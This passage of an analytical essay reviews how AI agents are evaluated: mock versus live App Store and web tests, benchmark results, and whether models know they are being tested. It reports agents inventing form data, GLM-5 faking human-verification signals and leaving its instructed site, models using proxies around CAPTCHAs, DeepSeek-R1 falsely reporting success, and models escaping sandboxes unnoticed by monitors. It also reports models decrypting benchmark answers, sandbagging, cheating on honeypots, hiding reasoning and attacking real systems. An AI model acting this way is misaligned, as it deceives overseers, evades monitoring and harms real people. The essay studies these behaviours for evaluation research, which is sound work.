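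| Invented phone number | Lost, unless the form requires one | Kept, if the forms are complete copies |
| Login and two-factor prompts | Lost | Kept, if the mock requires a login |
| Lost login details and cheaper checks | Lost | Kept, if the mock has a long wait |
| Apple's approval of an app with defects | Lost | Lost |
| Handling a rejection | Lost | Gained, since the live run never tested it |

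While the app sat in a queue for ten days, the agent lost track of its login details and found a cheaper way to work. A mock that skipped the wait could miss both. The mock could keep the wait by holding back its decision for ten days. It could also speed up the agent's clock so that ten simulated days passed in a few hours. This would save time, but the agent would still pay for every check.

A complete copy of Apple's forms would have let evaluators catch the invented phone number without having to predict it. If they had copied only the fields they considered important, they might have left out the phone number field.

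A mock review could not have shown that Apple would accept the app. A program that strictly applied Apple's published rules might have rejected it for the dead switch, and a more lenient one would have passed it, but neither result would be evidence of how Apple itself would decide. Apple's actual approval does provide that evidence, though only from one case.

Apple raised no substantive objections, so even the live run did not show how the agent would handle a rejection, which Kapoor and colleagues consider a plausible point of failure. They could have tried to provoke one by submitting a deliberately faulty app, but that would have wasted reviewers' time, which the researchers had avoided in their rehearsals.

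A mock is better suited to this question. Evaluators could save the agent's state at submission, as Andon does with its businesses, and run it from there many times. The simulated reviewer could object to the dead switch in one run and, in another, give a reason so vague that the agent has to ask what it means. Basing the messages on real rejection notices from developers would make them more realistic. The evaluators would learn how the agent handles a range of rejections, but not how often Apple would issue them.

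### Web agents on replicas and on live sites

The App Store run was a single case. Studies of web agents, which work through a browser, cover many more tasks and give some idea of how much difference a live site makes.

For *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built replicas of 11 websites, including Airbnb, Gmail and Uber, and wrote 112 tasks for them. They fixed prices, dates and availability so that every attempt would start from the same conditions. They also removed CAPTCHAs and logged the agents in beforehand. The best model in their 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of the tasks, and GPT-4o completed 14.29%. Bot detection can't explain the failures, because the replicas had none. One advantage of replicas over live sites is that an evaluator can slow the connection or make the imitation Uber fail to find a driver, and see how the agent copes.

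*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food or applying for a job, on 144 live websites. The agent used the real site until the last step, when the researchers' software blocked the request that would have placed the order or sent the application. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Human annotators completed all 153, typically in under five minutes each, although the researchers had excluded tasks that required a government ID or a code sent to a phone.

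Blocking the last request protects the websites but also prevents them from responding, so ClawBench can't show whether a shop would have declined the card or a landlord would have questioned the application. In that respect, it is less open than the App Store run, in which the agent submitted the app.

ClawBench also suggests that the invented phone number was not an isolated error. On a task for the charity Make-A-Wish, Sonnet 4.6 entered a phone number it had not been given, and the automatic judge still passed the run. Both agents were Claude models on OpenClaw, so other systems may not do this.

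It would be a mistake to compare REAL's 41% with ClawBench's 33% and attribute the difference to live websites, because the models and tasks were different. Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison themselves. They point out that Sonnet 4.6 scores far higher on sandboxed benchmarks such as OSWorld, and conclude that success there does not carry over to everyday tasks on live sites. The model is the same this time, but the tasks aren't, and ClawBench's may simply be harder. (They also describe REAL as a test on live websites, which it isn't.)

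*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers collected 109 tasks from users, had two of five models attempt each one on the live web, and asked the user which did better. DeepSeek-R1 came first, even though it was the only model that couldn't process images. The votes give a ranking but no success rate. The researchers also ignored votes that both agents had done badly, so the winner of a comparison may have failed the task.

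*WebHarbor* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. It describes replicas of 153 websites, including the 15 in WebVoyager, an older benchmark that uses live sites. Four agents worked on both versions of those 15 sites:

| Agent | Live sites | Replicas | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 |
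| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 |

Every agent scored higher on the replicas than on the live sites, and the ranking stayed the same. Both sets of scores cover the same agents and sites, but the tasks may not have been identical, and at least one of the live scores appears to come from another team's paper. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact differences in score.

The differences also don't show that agents are less skilled on real pages. WebHarbor found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date because the websites had changed. If an agent failed all of those and otherwise did as well as on the replicas, its live score would be 78% of its replica score. For the larger Qwen model, that would be about 60%, below the 66.4% it actually scored, so outdated tasks alone could explain its whole gap. They could also explain the whole gap for the two smallest agents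 and most of the gap for GPT-5.1.

A training experiment is more direct evidence that good replicas have much in common with real sites. WebHarbor trained a small model entirely on replicas, none of them copies of WebVoyager's sites, and then tested it on the live web. The model completed 81.2% of WebVoyager's tasks, compared with 74.1% for a model that another team had trained on live sites from the same starting point. On a second live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the replica-trained model scored 70.4% and the other model 67.0%. These figures exclude attempts spoiled by a CAPTCHA or similar problem, so they measure how well an agent uses a site it can access.

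The best models can now complete most tasks on replica websites. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of WebHarbor's 306 test tasks when programs checked the results, so REAL's low scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what current agents can do on websites that don't block them.

### Lost ability and blocked access

Many live websites try to block bots. In the WebHarbor team's experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. If an evaluator counts these as failures, the score partly measures the websites' defences. It also depends on the evaluator's network setup. Anupam and colleagues note that an agent might meet fewer CAPTCHAs if it kept changing its network address. The same agent could then score higher without being more capable.

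ClawBench's logs allow a rough separation of blocks from errors. Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's 102 failures and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Anti-bot wall | 8 |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Repeated the same actions until time ran out | 3 |
| Made up information | 2 |

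If these failures are typical, anti-bot walls affected about 31 of the 102. If the websites had let the agent in and it had completed all of those tasks, its score would have risen from 33% to about 54%. If it had completed them at the same rate as the tasks it could reach, its score would have been about 42%. Blocked access was therefore a major cause of failure but probably not the main one. Sonnet 4.6 also failed often on sites that let it in, for example by filling a basket and starting the checkout form but never placing the order.

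GPT-5.4's 6.5% score needs a different explanation. It ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and in a typical run it made only four tool calls and sent no web requests. Because it hardly visited the websites, its score is weak evidence of how difficult they are, and it might have given up just as quickly on replicas.

A pop-up banner differs from a CAPTCHA as an obstacle because a competent user can just close it. Anupam and colleagues gave their five models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which shows visitors a privacy notice. DeepSeek-R1 never noticed the banner, yet it reported finishing its tasks more often than any other model. Missing the banner is a failure of the agent, and the misleading reports make it worse. *WebForge* (2026) describes generated websites that include pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, so evaluators don't need the live web to test whether an agent can handle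 banners.

How an agent responds when a site blocks it may matter more than the points it loses. One ClawBench task was to apply for a flat through the property site Zillow, which required visitors to press and hold a button to prove they were human. The model GLM-5 tried to fake the touch and mouse signals. When that failed, it switched to another rental site, against its instructions, and submitted nothing there either.

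Anupam and colleagues studied such workarounds with 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably showed their agents a CAPTCHA. OpenAI's o4-mini tried the widest range, including archived copies of pages and public proxies, which hide where a request comes from. The researchers take this as a sign that o4-mini is better at getting around CAPTCHAs, but they counted which methods each model tried, not how often they worked. Expedia might see the same behaviour as an attempt to evade its rules. Evaluators can't observe this behaviour on replicas without CAPTCHAs, like those in REAL, but they could add a CAPTCHA to a replica and watch what the agent does without bothering a real company.

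In the App Store run, the agent could hand any CAPTCHA to a person, which would be hard to arrange for the 1,224 runs in ClawBench.

### Changing websites and answers online

Openness also prevents anyone from repeating a live test under the same conditions, even with human help. According to Anupam and colleagues, WebVoyager expected the answers to only 22.3% of its tasks to stay the same in the short term.

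BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, avoids part of this problem because its answers are short facts that should not change. The questions are hard because the agent has to search the live web for several obscure clues and combine them. The search results may change even if the answer doesn't, and giving every model the same search tool isn't enough to fix this. Zhu, Sun and colleagues point to BFCL V4, a test of tool use that standardises the tools for searching and opening pages, although the pages can still change between runs.

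In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 the questions and answers and had it look for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages were enough to answer each question. The researchers also added pages on related subjects that did not contain the answer, so that agents would still have to search.

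The fixed version includes only 830 of the original questions. The other 436 were left out, mostly because nobody could find or download all the evidence for them. The fixed version may therefore be missing some of the hardest searches, and its scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the original.

In return, the researchers could change one part of the system at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a traditional search method that matches keywords, and 70.1% with a newer method that compares meanings, using the same documents. The change also reversed some rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 by 19.0% to 15.5% with keyword search but lost by 28.7% to 36.1% with the newer method. On the live web, where companies may use different search engines, evaluators could easily mistake the effect of the search engine for a difference between models.

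Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents at once. It answered 93.5% of the questions, compared with 14.6% when it had to find the documents by keyword search. Most of the difficulty for this model was therefore in finding the evidence, which is the part of the task that a fixed collection changes most.

Searching a collection of 100,195 documents is probably easier than searching the web, which is far larger. To check, the researchers expanded the collection to about 9.8 million documents and retested two weaker models. With the newer search method, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% for one model and 8.3% for the other. With keyword search, it rose slightly. Both models were still more accurate with the newer method, so the small collection seems adequate for comparing search methods but less reliable for predicting how often an agent would succeed on the web.

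A fixed collection also helps keep agents from looking up the answers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists cases of web agents opening the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data.

The App Store run will become harder to repeat for the same reasons. Kapoor and colleagues published its full logs, which helps outside scrutiny but also gives future agents a detailed record of a successful submission. Apple's reviews appear to have slowed, and Apple may change its rules now that it knows about the experiment. If a newer model did better next year, it would be hard to tell whether the model was more capable, had found the logs or had gone through a different review process.

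*TimeWarp* (2026) tests how agents cope with website changes in a controlled setting, using several versions of the same sites kept in containers. This can show whether an agent depends on a particular layout, but only for the changes included in the test.

On live sites, evaluators can at least keep a thorough record. For each ClawBench run, Zhang and colleagues saved video, screenshots, web traffic, the agent's messages and its actions in the browser. Other researchers can use this record to check why an agent failed, even after the website has changed, but not to find out how another agent would have done on the same site that day.

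## Whether the agent knows it is being tested

Before the App Store run, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were evaluating it. Many evaluators would avoid this, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell testing from deployment and adapt to it, for instance by behaving more safely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, uses the term for the recognition alone, whether the model states it or it appears only in the model's internal activity. The second definition is more useful here, because a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

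### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Capability evaluations measure what an agent can do, such as getting an app through Apple's review, while alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies to a supplier.

In one experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their reasoning. One was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without the usual safeguards. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, this model refused in 64% of its runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. If it also refused 64% of the time in that sandbox, about 16% of its runs there ended in an unnoticed escape (0.36 × 0.45).

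The 45% is mainly evidence of what Mythos 5.2 can do, and the 64% of what it tends to do. If it refused because it suspected a test, it might refuse much less often in real use, but its successful escapes would still show that it could get out of that sandbox.

### Why Kapoor and colleagues told their agent

Kapoor and colleagues had practical reasons for telling the agent it was being tested. Capable models may work this out from other clues anyway. The researchers also publish their evaluations, so a future agent could come across a description of one during unrelated work. Telling the agent also let them explain that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They worried that without this explanation the agent might not ask for help when it should, which would lead them to underestimate it.

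They mainly argue that a model that succeeds at a task can do it, whether or not it knew it was being tested, so this awareness is mostly a problem for alignment evaluations. Apple approved the app, and the agent's knowledge of the test can't have made Apple's reviewers more lenient. Likewise, Carlini's finished compiler either compiles a program or doesn't, whatever Claude believed while writing the compiler.

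This works for successes but not for failures, because a model may deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or try less hard. Suppose an agent could complete 60% of a set of tasks but fails a quarter of those because it holds back. Its score would be 45% (0.6 × 0.75), and the score would not reveal the missing 15 points. This matters especially for open-world evaluations, which aim to find the most an agent can do. Kapoor and colleagues avoided the problem only because their agent succeeded.

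Low effort can also look like low ability in the logs. Kirgis and colleagues found that their research agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, and attributed this to poor awareness of resources. An agent that saw no reason to work harder on a test might have left a similar log. Evaluators could check by running the same task several times with the agent told that it is being tested and several times without.

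Awareness can also raise a score. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the benchmark's answers online and decrypt them. A model that thought the question was an ordinary request would have had no reason to look for an answer key. A correct answer found this way shows a different ability from the one BrowseComp is meant to measure. Cheating is common, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

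The argument therefore holds only if the agent did the task in the intended way. The App Store run meets this condition better than most benchmarks do. It had no answer key, and Kapoor and colleagues read the logs.

### The invented phone number

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framing may have encouraged the agent to invent the phone number. The framing combined the disclosure with a rule that avoidable requests for help would count against the agent. The rule seems the likelier cause, since an employee whose boss counted every question might also start guessing. But it may not be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made up a phone number in ClawBench, where presumably nobody was standing by to help.

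Evaluators could separate the effect of mentioning the test from the effect of counting requests for help by running four versions of the task, one for each combination. A copy of Apple's forms would be enough. Suppose that, in 50 runs of each version, the agent invented details in 30% of the runs where requests were counted and 10% of the runs where they weren't, whether or not it had been told about the test. The scoring rule would then be the cause, and evaluators could drop it and keep telling the agent about the test.

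The argument for disclosure also doesn't cover the phone number. Kapoor and colleagues treat it as evidence about the agent's alignment, because it is hard to predict when an agent that sometimes asks for help will silently invent data instead. That is a claim about what the agent tends to do, and they say that awareness of being tested can distort such evidence. The run is good evidence that the agent could get a simple app approved, but much weaker evidence of how often it would invent data for an employer who hadn't mentioned a test.

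Keeping quiet about the test might not have helped much. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research had tested early versions of that model before its release. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it had learned much about the model's alignment.

### How often models suspect a test

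Models once rarely said they suspected they were being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of Anthropic's behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

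Anthropic also looked in the model's internal activity for signs that it knew it was being tested. As cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

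| Measurement | What counts as awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's audits of Sonnet 4.5 | The model says that it may be in a test | 10–15% |
| AISI's pre-release test of Mythos 5.2 | The model considers that it may be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 | Internal activity links awareness to a choice | 43% |

The 96% and 43% figures are compatible. They come from different scenarios, and a model can consider that it may be in a test, then decide that it probably isn't or that it makes no difference. Because scenarios differed, the rise from 10–15% to 96% also can't be read as a growth rate, although results from the four models scored by Anthropic's newer method suggest that awareness is increasing.

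Counts based on what a model writes could also become less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI tells them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Recent models can also do more without writing anything down. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six. A future model might therefore recognise a test without mentioning it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its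 assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The 43% figure does not show whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. This is cheema's main objection to Anthropic's account, and it is fair, because readers need the direction and size of the effect to adjust the other results. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude can point out that it may be in a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. If a model did this perfectly, even 100% awareness would not distort the results.

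*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Greater suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Opus 5.5 scored almost the same (3.3%) with less awareness of being tested, according to Anthropic's internal measure.

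To test whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, it is better to change only what the model knows than to compare suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones. A model is probably more suspicious when a scenario is contrived or the temptation is obvious, and either of these could change its behaviour directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used the better method with a honeypot, a task that offers an easy way to cheat. One version began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

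The finding also applies, at least roughly, to Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. The before-and-after comparison covers a single environment, and real users don't usually begin a request by announcing a benchmark.

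On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But on an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. It seems to peralice that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and has mainly become better at not cheating on honeypots it can recognise. If so, a developer who relied on honeypots would greatly overestimate the improvement.

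A little algebra shows when awareness makes a test misleading. Let *q*ₜ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and *q*ₗ the share of live runs in which it does. Let *m*ₛ be its rate of misbehaviour when it is suspicious and *m*ₙ the rate when it isn't. If these two rates are the same in tests and live use, then

live rate − test rate = (*q*ₜ − *q*ₗ)(*m*ₙ − *m*ₛ)

Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% when it doesn't, as in peralice's honeypot, and that it is suspicious in 96% of tests but never in live use. It would cheat in about 8% of tests and 34% of live runs. The gap disappears if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behavior.

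Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude Fable considered withholding a refund because the customer wasn't real. When a model behaves worse because it thinks nobody will suffer, *m*ₛ is larger than *m*ₙ, and the test exaggerates how badly the model would treat people it believed were real. The LessWrong post *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites "Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware", by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, on this possibility. AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but says it can't rule out that awareness affected their behaviour.

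### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can also try to make the test less recognisable, which lowers *q*ₜ. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are in a test. OpenAI has built evaluations from production traffic, meaning users' real conversations with ChatGPT. It removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. Another model then checks the new replies for problems such as deception. No user receives the new replies, so a bad one does no harm.

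The method gives the new model a real person's request, with the typing errors and odd details that an invented scenario tends to lack. OpenAI found that models were much less likely to suspect a test with these requests than in its traditional evaluations. The replies also showed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for something, a habit that nobody had written a test for.

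The main limitation is that the user can't respond to the new reply, so a test of this kind shows what the model would say next but not how a dispute would develop over an hour. Agents are harder to test this way because someone has to simulate the result of every file they open and every website they visit, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistencies in these results can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Detecting rare behaviour also requires a large sample. If a model deceives users once in 10,000 replies, a sample of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no case (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Past conversations also can't include requests that people will make only when a more capable model is available.

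AISI built a scaffold that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often in this scaffold than in Petri, the Anthropic framework it is based on. AISI then summarised anonymous tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them through the scaffold. A model that suspects a test even on these tasks is probably reacting to the scaffold, while one that suspects a test only on invented tasks is reacting to those tasks. The summaries are an imperfect substitute for the originals, since summarising may remove the untidy details that make a request look real.

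### Whether live deployment solves the problem

In a live deployment, the customers and websites are real, so the agent won't find the inconsistencies of a badly built simulation, but it may still believe it is in one.

The clearest example is the July 2026 incident in which agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied the model's reasoning in the incident and in simulated replications in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. They found similar results in other companies' models.

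This test gave the agent more reason to doubt what was real than managing a shop or café would. The instructions described a challenge, and the agent could reach both simulated systems and a real network. An evaluator who opens a sandbox to the internet can't assume that the model will notice where the simulation ends. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in supposedly closed tests had reached real systems, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describe.

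A mistaken belief that it is in a simulation doesn't fully excuse a model's bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right when the model has poor grounds for thinking it is in a simulation, because a model that talks itself into thinking real people are simulated could do the same after release. When the grounds are good, as with the simulated vending-machine customer, the behaviour is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real person.

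The App Store run shows that an agent can deal with the live world and still know it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues' agent knew about the test, but Apple's reviewers were real, so their approval was evidence of ability. A live run in which nobody mentions a test would be better evidence of tendency, if the model doesn't suspect one anyway. Andon could measure this by searching its agents' logs for signs that they suspected a test, both in the real shops and in the simulated copies. That would give estimates of *q*ₗ and *q*ₜ for the same model and business, but they would count only the suspicions that the agents wrote down.
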